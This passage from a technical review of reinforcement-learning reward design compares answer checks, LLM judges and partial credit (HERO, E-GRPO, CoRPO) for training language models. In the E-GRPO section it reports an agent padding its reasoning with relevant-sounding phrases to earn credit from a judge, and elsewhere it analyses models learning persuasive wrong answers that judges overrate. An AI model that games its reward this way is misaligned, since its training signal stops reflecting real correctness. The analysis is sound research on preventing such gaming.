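where k sets how quickly M rises with S. The paper's main text gives a range of 0.5 to 2, and its appendix gives 0.4 to 3. As published, the formula multiplies every reward in the group by M, and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel that. The weighting has an effect only if the code applies M to the advantages, as the method's name, variance-aware advantage reweighting, suggests.

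### How HERO performed

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems at a time, for up to 20 passes. On four sets of competition and university problems with easily checked answers, the model trained with HERO averaged 62.0%, compared with 58.3% for the answer check alone and 56.4% for the judge alone. On two sets with answers that are harder to check, where GPT-4o marked the model's answers against reference answers, HERO averaged 66.3%, the answer check alone 57.1% and the judge alone 54.6%.

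HardVerify-Math, one of those harder sets, has 250 problems. The table gives its scores separately because the tests of HERO's components use it but not the other harder set.

| Reward | Easy-to-check average | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Added, w = 0.1 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Added, w = 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Added, w = 0.9 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Judge alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
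| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| HERO without prompt weighting | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO with a judge ten times larger | 62.8 | 71.4 |

On the easy-to-check tests, adding the judge's score to the check's at a weight of w = 0.1 did worse than using either alone. This is odd because, with groups of eight, that weight is low enough to keep wrong answers from gaining whenever one response is correct, provided the judge's scores lie between 0 and 1. HERO at ±0.05 has almost the same effective weight.

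The scale of the judge's scores may explain this result. The raw scores can go far above 1, so unless the program rescales them first, they can still dominate at a nominal weight of 0.1. HERO's rescaling fixes the judge's range in every mixed group. If scale is the reason, the sweep shows the danger of adding scores on different scales, and a small weight on properly scaled scores might do nearly as well as HERO. The result could also be chance, because the average falls, rises and falls again as w goes from 0 to 0.9, which looks like variation between runs.

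HERO's lead over the answer check is better supported because it appeared in several comparisons. On easily checked tests, HERO led by 9.4 points after training on hard-to-check problems and by 2.7 points after training on a mixture. With OctoThinker-8B, a weaker starting model, HERO also averaged higher than either the check or the judge alone in all three training conditions. However, after training on easily checked problems, it scored lower than both on HardVerify-Math.

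Part of the lead on the harder tests probably comes from making up for a strict answer check. Replacing the rule-based check with a language model's verdict, without using any judge scores, raised the average on those tests from 57.1% to 62.5%.

The larger judge made little difference, which Tao and colleagues take as evidence that HERO works with small judges that take little compute to run. The result also leaves some doubt about how much the model learns from the judge's finer distinctions. Their evidence that the judge ranks well is a median AUROC of 0.92, which measures how well it separates correct answers from wrong ones. But HERO uses the answer check to make that separation, and uses the judge only to rank answers that got the same result from the check.

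Judges are often much worse at ranking equally correct answers. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) ranks responses by hard rules first, then by their average score on softer principles if they tie on the rules. On the 41–42% of benchmark pairs that tied, the better response scored higher on the principles only 58–59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The judge's ordering can still help. Wu and colleagues had Qwen3-14B compare its own attempts at fixing software bugs, with access to the reference fix, and used the comparisons to adjust the rewards of failed attempts. The share of bugs it fixed rose from 31.0% to 33.2%. When they assigned adjustments of the same size at random, the share was 30.9%, so the gain did not come merely from making the rewards differ.

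With ranking limited to the successful attempts, the model fixed 32.0% of bugs, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in three tries fell from 45.0% to 44.0%. In HERO, too, ranking the wrong answers contributed more to the gain than ranking the correct ones.

Tao and colleagues also varied the width of the bands. On easily checked problems, ±0.05 worked best, and wider bands added noise. With mixed training data, ±0.1 and ±0.2 did better, up to a point. The width can affect only groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. If every answer is correct, widening the band multiplies all the differences between rewards by the same factor, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor.

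### When every answer is correct

This cancellation is the main hazard of tie-breaking. If four correct responses have judge scores of 0.80, 0.82, 0.80 and 0.82, their mean is 0.81 and their standard deviation is 0.01, so their advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1. A group with two correct and two wrong answers gets advantages of the same size from the answer check alone. A difference of 0.02 in judge scores therefore changes the model as strongly as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

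Narrowing the band or lowering w does not help. In HERO, the four rewards are 0.95, 1.05, 0.95 and 1.05, and the advantages are again ±1. Additive mixing and the hard gate have the same problem, because both reduce to R = (1 − w) + wq when every answer is correct. In that case, all three schemes train the model on the judge's scores alone.

Groups with only correct answers are common on easy problems. If a model answers a problem correctly 90% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight contain no wrong answer. These groups have no effect on training when only the answer check is used, so adding a judge can give a large share of the training data a full-sized effect.

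Whether this is harmful depends on how much of the difference in scores is real. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each score as a response's true quality plus noise. The variance of the scores in a group is then roughly

$$\sigma^2 \approx \mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$$

where f is true quality and τ² is here the variance of the noise. GRPO rescales the total to 1, whatever its source. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the noise has one of 0.05, about 96% of the variance behind the update is noise.

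When Jia and colleagues ran their separate-scoring judge four times on the same responses, the average variance of its scores was 0.026, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.16. With that much variation, a score difference of 0.02 is too small to rank two answers reliably.

A judge's random errors at least partly cancel over many updates, but its consistent preferences don't. In image generation, most pictures can't be checked for correctness, so the ranking in every group depends on the judge alone, as it does when all the answers in a group are correct. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Pref-GRPO* that judges often gave similar images nearly identical scores, and that the size of the update grew in proportion to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a group's scores. With one judge, the images gradually became unnaturally dark as their scores rose. With another,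 they became oversaturated.

A more careful judge doesn't necessarily reduce the danger. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes a test with several equally valid answers per question, which favours judges whose scores vary less among correct answers than between correct and incorrect ones. This is sensible, but HERO's rescaling and GRPO's division both remove the information that the correct answers scored nearly the same.

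### Keeping small differences small

The most direct remedy is to subtract the mean and not divide. As *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains, this is the main difference between GRPO and a variant called Dr. GRPO. Another option is to keep the division but set a floor under the standard deviation, or to treat close scores as equal. For the group with scores of 0.80 and 0.82, the advantages would be:

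| Method | Gate, w = 0.5 | HERO, ±0.05 | Two right and two wrong, check alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
| No division | ±0.005 | ±0.05 | ±0.5 |
| Floor of 0.43 on the standard deviation | ±0.01 | ±0.12 | ±1 |
| Judge scores rounded to the nearest 0.1 | 0 | 0 | ±1 |

The floor of 0.43 is the smallest nonzero standard deviation that the answer check can produce in a group of four, so it never affects groups scored by the check alone. HERO's advantages stay ten times larger than the gate's because HERO stretches any difference in judge scores to the full width of the band before passing it to GRPO. HERO's prompt weighting helps a little, but even its lowest setting would only shrink an advantage of ±1 to ±0.4.

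Li and colleagues provide the best evidence for dropping the division. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on open-ended prompts with a reward model's scores. Dropping the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative-writing prompts. The responses also became slightly more varied. The change had little effect on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, which fits the explanation that division does harm mainly when scores are noisy and close together.

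Some evidence favors keeping the division. In *GDPO*'s tool-calling runs, removing it left the model with no correctly formatted responses. Removing it also makes rare successes on hard problems count about half as much relative to common ones. The only correct answer among 16 gets an advantage of +3.87 with the division and +0.94 without it, while the responses in a half-correct group go from ±1 to ±0.5.

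A less drastic change is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which doesn't become tiny when one group's scores are close. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) explains why this can matter for a model that recommends items. The model's reward was the share of people who had named an item. If only one list in a group matched anything, dividing by the group's standard deviation gave a match with one person in 40 the same advantage as a match with all 40. One run trained this way diverged after about 850 steps, while the model kept improving with the batch-wide standard deviation. The divergence was a worst case, though, because a second model trained without trouble on the group's standard deviation once the researchers controlled response length, and did better with it than with the batch-wide one.

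The researchers settled on a coarser reward, which is 1 if anyone named the item and 0 otherwise. With eight right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation of a mixed group is between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it can't magnify differences much. The standard deviation of judge scores has no such lower limit. Rounding the scores creates ties and helps in most cases, but the problem remains for scores on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, 0.84 and 0.86 round to 0.8 and 0.9, and the advantages are again ±1.

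A threshold for ignoring small differences has to be applied before any rescaling. Wu and colleagues ignore attempts whose scores are within half a standard deviation of the average for their set. This removes the middle of the ranking, but it wouldn't remove the difference between 0.80 and 0.82 in the group of four, because every score there is 0.87 standard deviations from the average under their slightly different formula. In their tests on failed attempts, the threshold raised accuracy from 32.0% to 32.6% and a smoother version reached 33.2%, but differences this small could be due to chance.

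A judge can also compare answers in pairs instead of scoring each one separately. Wang and colleagues had a judge compare every pair of images in a group and used each image's win rate as its reward. Their model scored 69.5% on their benchmark of how well images match their descriptions, compared with 63.6% for the best model trained on ordinary scores. It also avoided the dark and oversaturated styles. The two models were trained with different judge models, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of win rates.

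Win rates are more widely spaced than clustered scores, but standardised advantages have the same overall size either way. If a judge must pick a winner from every pair and ranks four equally good answers consistently, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the advantages run from +1.34 to −1.34. Pairwise comparison can make the order more reliable, but it can't make the update smaller unless the judge is allowed to declare ties.

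Jia and colleagues' tiers let the judge rank correct answers as equal. If it puts every correct answer in one tier, they all earn 1, and an all-correct group has no effect on the model. Tiering also needs only one judge call per prompt, whereas comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28. In the repeated-judging test, the variance of the rewards was 0.016 with tiers, compared with 0.026 for separate scores. Some of that reduction may be because wrong answers always earn 0 from the ranking, so their rewards can't vary.

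## Hard problems on which every sampled answer is wrong

When every answer in a group is wrong, a judge that magnifies small differences can teach the model to write more persuasive wrong answers. The same magnification does less harm when every answer is correct, because the model still gives correct answers. A hard gate prevents the harm in the all-wrong case by giving every response a reward of 0. The advantages are then also 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem, just as with the answer check alone.

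### How often a whole group fails

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all G attempts in a group fail with probability

$$(1-p)^G$$

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |

The problem quickly becomes rarer as the success rate p rises. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, at least 83.2% of groups of eight answers contain both right and wrong ones.

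A gated judge affects training even less often, because its scores change the advantages only if at least two responses in a group are correct. If each response has a 1% chance of being correct, that happens in about 0.3% of groups of eight and 13% of groups of 64. A developer who gates careful rubrics for very hard problems will therefore get almost no use out of them at first.

Problems on which every sampled answer is wrong can make up much of a training set. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the hard problems within 16 attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between the share of all-wrong problems and relative performance. A weaker model will fail on more problems whatever the cause, so this correlation doesn't show that all-wrong problems hold a model back.

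The loss of training signal on these problems may be temporary, because the model also learns from easier ones. If that raises the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 5%, the share of groups of eight with at least one correct answer rises from 8% to 34%. Withholding rubric credit from wrong answers does the most harm on problems where the chance is so close to zero that training on easier problems doesn't lead to any correct answers.

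### What the judge teaches instead

Suppose the model samples four wrong answers, and the judge scores them 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The table shows the rewards from additive mixing at w = 0.5 and from HERO with bands of ±0.05.

| Response | q | Reward, added | Reward, HERO | Advantage, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive but wrong | 0.9 | 0.45 | +0.050 | +1.71 |
| Poor and wrong | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.050 | −0.69 |
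| Poor and wrong | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.050 | −0.69 |
| Slightly better but wrong | 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.036 | −0.34 |

As in all-correct groups, dividing by the standard deviation cancels both w and the width of the band. The persuasive wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.71, almost the same as the +1.73 that the answer check gives the only correct answer in a group of four.

All-wrong groups also outnumber groups with a correct answer by about 12 to 1 at p = 0.01 and G = 8. Training on such a problem therefore mostly teaches the model which features of a wrong answer the judge scores highly.

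Without the division, the persuasive wrong answer's advantage is 0.25 under addition and 0.07 under HERO. A lone correct answer in a group of four scored by the check has an advantage of 0.75. So HERO's narrow bands limit the judge's influence on all-wrong groups only if the training code doesn't divide.

It is unclear whether Tao and colleagues divide the advantage by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. They say they chose a small range so that the answer check would be the main influence on training, but they give no formula for the advantage. They used GRPO in the software package verl, which divides by default. But division would cancel their prompt weighting as published, and switching the weighting off lowered their scores. Perhaps the code doesn't divide, or it applies the weights after dividing, or the difference in scores was chance.

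The second possibility would make the problem worse, because an all-wrong group with one very persuasive answer has widely spread judge scores and so gets a high weight. A weight of 3, the highest in the paper's appendix, would raise that answer's advantage from +1.71 to +5.1.

HERO's guarantee that correct answers outrank wrong ones holds either way, but it is irrelevant to a group with no correct answers. A developer who wants the bands to work in such a group should either stop dividing by the standard deviation or set a minimum for it.

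### Why HERO gained from ranking wrong answers

In Tao and colleagues' experiments, ranking the wrong answers helped more than ranking the correct ones did, even though one would expect it to do harm given this arithmetic.

| Judge scores used for | Easy-to-check average | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| No answers (check alone) | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Correct answers only | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
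| Both (HERO) | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The paper reports the third row as an improvement on 59.4 and 62.2 but doesn't make clear which version produced those figures. They presumably come from the version that ranked only correct answers, since they are higher than the figures for the check alone.

Tao and colleagues explain that wrong answers contain many kinds of error, so ranking them gives the model more to learn from. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate all-wrong groups from mixed ones. In a mixed group, the correct answer usually keeps the wrong ones below the mean reward, and the judge's scores mostly determine how much each wrong answer is penalized.

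To build the easily checked training set, Tao and colleagues generated solutions to about 40,000 problems and sampled 2,000 of those whose solutions passed the check. This selection probably removed most problems that were far out of reach. The experiment is therefore good evidence for ranking wrong answers on problems a model sometimes solves, but weaker evidence for doing so when p is 0.01.

The runs on hard-to-check problems are closer to the case at issue because Tao and colleagues chose problems whose generated solutions had failed the check, so all-zero groups must have been common. After training on the check alone, the model averaged 47.4% on the easy-to-check tests, slightly below its 48.2% before reinforcement learning. With HERO, it averaged 56.8%. The judge clearly helped, although some of the "wrong" answers it ranked were probably correct but written in a form the check couldn't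 parse.

Their judge also had an advantage over most rubric judges because it was a reward model trained to predict whether mathematical solutions are correct. When such a model gives a wrong answer a high score, that is much stronger evidence that the answer was nearly right than a high score for clarity would be.

### Credit for near misses

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision*, award partial credit without a judge. In one of their examples, the question is who directed the 1997 film starring the actor who won the Best Actor Oscar for *The Revenant*. An agent that identifies Leonardo DiCaprio and *Titanic* but names the wrong director has completed most of the steps, yet the answer check gives it 0, the same score as an agent that misunderstood the question.

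Developers often generate such questions automatically from a chain of people, places and things, and then throw the chain away. Zhao and colleagues keep it. Their method, E-GRPO, counts how many of the chain's names appear word for word in the agent's reasoning, and divides this by the highest count in the group to get a match rate m between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ \alpha m & \text{if it is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if the response is malformed or too long} \end{cases}$$

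with α = 0.3. A near miss can still gain probability. If one of eight attempts is correct, one is a near miss with m = 1 and the other six match nothing, the near miss gets an advantage of +0.41. In an all-wrong group, the attempt that found the most names always gains.

Whether that is harmful depends on whether finding the names helps the agent reach the answer. Zhao and colleagues had an agent attempt each question eight times and compared its correct and failed attempts. The agent found more of the names in its correct attempts on 1,939 questions, and more in its failed attempts on 487. This is the right test to run before giving any partial credit, because it compares attempts at the same question.

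They also tried using a language model to judge which names the agent had found. The agent learned to pad its reasoning with relevant-sounding phrases that contained none of the names, and the judge gave it credit. Exact matching stopped this. They ignored names that appeared only in the search results, since an agent can retrieve a page without identifying the names on it.

Exact matching can also give credit for names an agent has only guessed, as an example from Zhao and colleagues happens to show. The question asks for a polar explorer, and the chain leading to him consists of the ship *Tegetthoff*, the International Polar Year and the Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal. An agent trained on the answer check alone answered Julius von Payer instead of Karl Weyprecht. Its reasoning still contains two of the three names, and it mentioned the medal only as a guess about what to look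 for. An agent trained with E-GRPO could in principle earn credit by listing likely names, though Zhao and colleagues don't report that theirs did.

E-GRPO beat the answer check in nearly every comparison. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a local copy of Wikipedia, the average score over seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 61.4% to 64.2%. Both the 7-billion and the 30-billion model also improved on each of four harder web-search benchmarks, although the larger model gained only 0.6 to 1.4 points. The smaller model's chance of solving a GAIA question at least once in three attempts rose from 44.7% to 51.5%, which is consistent with the idea that credit for near misses helps a model solve new problems.

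Zhang and colleagues later trained their own agents with E-GRPO, and the results were less consistent. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the answer check alone. The columns show model size and the context length allowed in the test.

| Benchmark | 4B, 64k | 4B, 128k | 30B, 64k | 30B, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | −1.4 | −0.2 | −2.9 | −0.4 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | −0.1 | +2.7 | −7.0 | −2.1 |
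| xbench-DeepSearch | +2.7 | +3.7 | +0.4 | +3.7 |
| GAIA | +1.9 | +1.3 | +1.7 | +4.2 |

In every test, E-GRPO did better on the two easier benchmarks and worse on BrowseComp, the hardest. If partial credit mainly helped with hard problems, the pattern should be the reverse. On a benchmark of long research reports, E-GRPO raised the smaller model's score from 34.8 to 36.6, but the larger model scored 36.1 with E-GRPO, compared with 39.3 with the answer check and 37.5 before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues were proposing a competing method, so they had less reason to tune E-GRPO than Zhao and colleagues did.

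### What the partial credit measures

In the same project, Zhang and colleagues' run that gave rubric credit to every attempt did worse on all four benchmarks than E-GRPO, which gives wrong answers a different kind of credit. Both used the same 4-billion-parameter model, questions and 128,000-token context.

| Credit for wrong answers | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
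| Names from the true chain | 14.5 | 20.2 | 45.0 | 42.4 |
| Rubric on cited evidence | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

Both measures follow the facts in the question, but they score wrong answers differently. The rubric requires whatever the agent found to fit the facts, have citations and connect to the agent's answer, but it doesn't require the agent to find the right people and things. Its score for a wrong answer therefore measures how well the agent supported that answer, while E-GRPO measures how much of the path to the right answer the agent found.

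This may not explain all of the difference, because the two methods also reward correct answers differently. E-GRPO gives every correct answer a reward of 1. In the rubric run, a correct answer with poor citations received as little as 0.7, which narrowed the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers.

Other experiments support this. In *ReCode*'s classifications, flawless reasoning was almost as common in failing programs as in passing ones, which suggests that credit for reasoning quality would barely reflect how close a program was to working. Word overlap is a crude measure, but it does compare a response with the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* compared it with exact matching as a reward, using three training runs for each reward and 51,713 test questions. The test counted only exact matches with the reference answer for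 all the models. After at most 180 steps, those trained on word overlap averaged 30.5%, and those trained on exact matches averaged 27.1% and did worst in every set of runs. When some of the runs continued for longer, the gap shrank from 3.4 points to 2.4, so part of the benefit was faster learning.

This kind of credit still rewards "Pierre Curie" when the correct answer is "Marie Curie", but a more persuasive explanation can't raise the score.

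### Keeping failed responses below zero

Another approach leaves the rewards alone and changes what GRPO compares them with. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, replace the group's mean with

$$b = \max(R_{\min},\ \bar{R})$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest reward that a correct response can earn. The advantage is $R_i - b$. A wrong response earns less than $R_{\min}$, so its advantage is always negative, even if it is the best in its group.

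Garg and colleagues trained a model to rate two candidate solutions, one right and one wrong. The model earned a reward of 0.5 or 1 for rating the right one higher, and −1 or −2 otherwise. In one example, a response that preferred the wrong solution earned −1 in a group whose mean reward was −1.125. GRPO gave this response an advantage of +0.125, while CoRPO, with a threshold of 0, gave it −1. In one batch from early in ordinary GRPO training, 18% of all responses failed but still received a positive advantage.

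For additive mixing at w = 0.5, the threshold would be 0.5, the reward for a correct response with a judge score of 0. The four wrong answers from the earlier example then get −0.05, −0.40, −0.40 and −0.35. All four lose probability, but the persuasive one loses the least.

CoRPO can make a persuasive wrong answer more likely even when it gives that answer a negative advantage. Suppose a model has only two ways to answer, one persuasive and one poor, both wrong, and uses each half the time. With CoRPO, their advantages are −0.05 and −0.40. Lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the other, and the poor answer is penalized much more, so on average the persuasive answer becomes more likely. If the baseline is instead the mean reward, 0.275, the advantages are +0.175 and −0.175, but the average shift towards the persuasive answer is the same, because subtracting a different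 constant from every reward doesn't change the average update.

Real models have more than two possible answers, and penalising every sampled answer can push them towards answers they haven't sampled, some of which may be correct. Individual updates also differ from the average. But a threshold can't stop a model from gradually learning which wrong answers the judge scores higher.

After raising the baseline, a developer should also avoid dividing by the group's standard deviation, because this can make the advantages absurdly large in magnitude. If four wrong answers earn 0.10, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.11, the standard deviation is 0.005, and the advantages are about −80 and −78. Garg and colleagues leave the division out of their analysis and note that the analysis holds under various ways of normalising. The division does preserve the signs of the advantages.

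A comparison of CoRPO with GRPO suggests that CoRPO's cautious baseline slows learning on hard problems. The test was how often a model trained on programming solutions judged a hard pair correctly at least once in 16 attempts. Halfway through training, the rate was 87.0% with GRPO and 75.6% with CoRPO. By the end, GRPO had fallen 5.3 points to 81.7% and CoRPO had risen 5.3 points to 80.9%. CoRPO transferred slightly better to mathematics, with an average accuracy of 61.7% against 60.2%. When the model was trained on mathematics instead, CoRPO did worse than GRPO on hard mathematics problems, at 37.8% against 41.1%, and the two methods transferred to programming about equally well.

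The reward in these experiments came from comparing the ratings with known labels, so there was no judge for a model to persuade. The experiments show that GRPO often reinforces failures when rewards have several levels, and that preventing this has a drawback, but they don't test the method against persuasive wrong answers.

### More attempts, or different problems

The simplest way to find a correct answer is to sample more responses. If each response has a 0.01 probability of being correct, a group needs about 230 responses for a 90% chance of containing at least one correct answer. At a probability of 0.001, it needs about 2,300. Larger groups work well for moderately hard problems but take a great deal of compute for harder ones.

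DAPO, an influential training method from 2025, discards groups whose rewards are all equal and samples again, so that every group in the batch contributes to training. This mostly moves computing power to problems of medium difficulty. Training becomes more efficient, but the hardest problems get no easier, and those with p near zero drop out of the batch.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several later methods that try to learn from the discarded groups. One of them, RL-ZVP, computes advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token. This produces an update without a judge, but the uncertainty doesn't show which wrong answer was closest to correct. *EP-GRPO* calls finding a principled signal for such groups an open challenge.

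Resampling can also fail without warning when a developer adds a judge's score to the reward. Judge scores almost never tie, so a filter that checks for equal total rewards will let through groups in which every answer is wrong. The filter has to use the answer check's results instead.

### Hints during sampling

A developer can also make the problem easier. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model the beginning of a reference solution and lets it write the rest. A controller adjusts the length of this prefix to bring the success rate near a target. Without division by the standard deviation, the positive advantages in a group with k correct answers add up to

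$$k\left(1-\frac{k}{G}\right)$$

For a group of eight, this is 0.875 with one correct answer and reaches its maximum of 2 with four. The answer check alone decides the reward, so a persuasive but wrong completion gets no reward. However, the method needs a worked solution for every problem, and when the prefix is long, the model mainly practises finishing solutions that someone else started.

Rubrics can also serve as hints. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o3 to write a reference answer and a rubric for each of about 10,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. The model being trained writes seven responses to each question. If the best one fails any criterion, the model gets that response back with the failed criteria and writes an improved version, which becomes the eighth response in the group.

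The table shows the average over 12 benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 44.6 |
| Answer check | 52.3 |
| Rubric reward, factual criteria only | 53.5 |
| Rubric reward, all criteria | 53.7 |
| Rubric reward and hints, factual criteria only | 55.2 |
| Rubric reward and hints, all criteria | 55.8 |

Adding hints to the rubric reward gained 2.1 points, more than the 1.4 points gained by adding the rubric reward to the answer check. The factual criteria, which cover intermediate and final results, accounted for most of both gains. Process criteria made up 72% of the total, but adding them to the reward raised the average by only 0.2 points. This again suggests that partial credit helps most when it is tied to correct results.

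Bi and colleagues give rubric credit even when the answer is wrong. A response that meets every factual criterion gets a reward of 1, and any other response gets the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including the process criteria. Training can therefore make a wrong answer with good process more likely. Using the hints doesn't require this reward, though. A developer could use the failed criteria to help the model write a better response, then reward that response only if its answer is correct.

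The hints may also reveal the answer. The judge sees the question, the response and one criterion, but no reference answer, so a factual criterion presumably has to state the correct result. If a response fails that criterion, the model gets the correct result in the hint. It can then write down the answer, fit reasoning to it and pass the answer check. Leaving any criterion that states the final answer out of the hints would prevent this, but fewer attempts would succeed.

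Training on responses that the model wouldn't have written unaided can itself hurt performance. Bi and colleagues tried two earlier methods, one that mixes in o3's solutions and one that uses critiques based on the correct answer. Both runs became unstable after about 100 steps and ended below the answer check, at 50.5 and 50.6. Their own method asks for a hint only when no response meets the whole rubric. Giving a hint for every question instead lowered the average from 55.8 to 53.8 and removed nearly all of the benefit.

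### Closing the gate gradually

A last option is to pay for good wrong answers early in training, when the model rarely succeeds, and stop later. Let g be a number that falls from 1 to 0 as training goes on. The reward

$$R = (1-w)c + wq\,[\,c + g(1-c)\,]$$

starts as additive mixing and ends as a hard gate. There is a good reason to do it in this order. A model needs time to discover what a judge overrates, so the judge's scores are most trustworthy at the start. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs with a weak judge fit this, since stronger judges rejected a growing share of the newly earned credit as training went on.

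Zhao and colleagues tried a version of this with their 30-billion-parameter agent, reducing α steadily from 0.3 to 0 over the first 60 of 80 steps. Compared with a constant α, accuracy was 0.1 to 0.3 points lower on three benchmarks and 0.6 points higher on the fourth, so the schedule made no clear difference.

Dividing by the standard deviation may be partly responsible. In an all-wrong group, the division cancels α just as it cancels w, so near misses get the same advantages at α = 0.01 as at α = 0.3. Partial credit on the hardest problems therefore stayed at full strength until α reached zero, then disappeared all at once. To close the gate gradually on these problems, a developer would have to multiply the advantages of all-wrong groups by g after the division, or not divide at all.

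## When the answer check is mistaken

Some groups of responses that are all marked wrong contain a correct answer that the check failed to recognise. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on 5,000 hard mathematics problems with eight responses to each. Early in training, a rule-based check found no correct answer for 50% of the problems. That share fell to 35% when language models reviewed the same responses.

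A check can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). A gate makes both mistakes more harmful, because the rubric reward also depends on the same verdict.

### What one mistaken verdict costs

A correct response should earn (1 − w) + wq under either scheme. If the check rejects it, addition still pays wq and the gate pays nothing, so the losses are

$$\text{added: } 1-w \qquad\qquad \text{gated: } (1-w)+wq$$

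When the check rejects a correct response, the response loses wq more reward under the gate than under addition, and this difference is largest for the best-explained answers. At w = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the response loses 0.50 under addition and 0.95 under the gate. A wrong response that the check accepts gains the same amounts.

Tao and colleagues give a real example. The reference answer to one problem is 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2. A model gave the same ten numbers but put −2 to 2 first and used two boxes. Two of three rule-based checkers rejected this answer.

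Suppose this response is well explained and has a judge score of 0.9. The other three in its group are a terse correct answer in the reference's order and two poor, wrong answers. The table shows the advantages at w = 0.5 when the check is accurate and when it rejects the reordered answer.

| Response | q | Added, sound check | Added, mistaken check | Gated, sound check | Gated, mistaken check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
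| Correct, well explained, reordered | 0.9 | +1.37 | +0.53 | +1.33 | −0.58 |
| Correct but terse | 0.3 | +0.55 | +1.38 | +0.60 | +1.73 |
| Poor and wrong (two) | 0.2 | −0.96 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.58 |

The advantages with the mistaken check are the same as in the earlier group from a hard problem, where the response with the 0.9 was wrong. Addition reinforces both persuasive wrong answers and good answers that the check rejected, while the gate penalizes both. So the case for a gate depends partly on how many of the rejected responses are correct.

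### What different checkers let through

Tao and colleagues tested their reward model and other kinds of checker on 750 responses to hard-to-check problems. In the table, recall is the share of correct answers that a checker accepts. The last column is calculated from their figures, which imply that about 52% of the responses were correct.

| Checker | Recall | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong among accepted | Correct among rejected |
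|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules (verl's math_reward) | 10.1% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 49% |
| Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 3.9% | 40% |
| verl's math_verify | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25% |
| Language model trained to check answers | 49.5% | 6.3% | 10.7% | 36% |
| Reward model, low threshold | 91.7% | 46.4% | 32.3% | 14% |
| Reward model, high threshold | 62.4% | 18.1% | 21.5% | 33% |

With the strict rules, a gate almost never gives credit for a wrong answer, but it also withholds credit from many correct ones. Suppose the model solves a problem half the time and each group has eight responses. The judge can influence gated training only if the check accepts at least two of them. With a perfect check, this happens in 96% of groups. The share falls to 82% when the check's recall is 68.4%, to 48% when recall is 38.6%, and to 6% when recall is 10.1%.

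Those percentages depend on the check's mistakes being independent, which they aren't. If the reference answer has an awkward form, the check tends to reject every correct response to that problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a correlation of 0.53 between such failures within groups of eight, though problem difficulty may explain part of it. The loss is therefore concentrated in certain kinds of problem, which may never earn any rubric credit.

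The reward model with a low threshold has the opposite fault of accepting nearly half of the wrong answers. A gate built on it would remove only about half of the judge credit that addition gives wrong answers, and even that assumes persuasiveness doesn't affect which ones get through. If the same reward model also supplies q, the gate lets through exactly the wrong answers that the model rates highly, so gating amounts to a cut-off on the judge's own score.

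Rule-based checks do better on ordinary training problems. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 99% of the answers such checks accepted were correct, and that they accepted 86% of correct answers on average. That share fell to 78% on the hardest set and was also lower for stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers. Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 responses that a popular checker had rejected, and two language models agreed that 38.5% were correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of these by hand and disagreed with one.

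### How the errors affect training

If a check's mistakes are random, the useful quantity is

$$J = \text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate}$$

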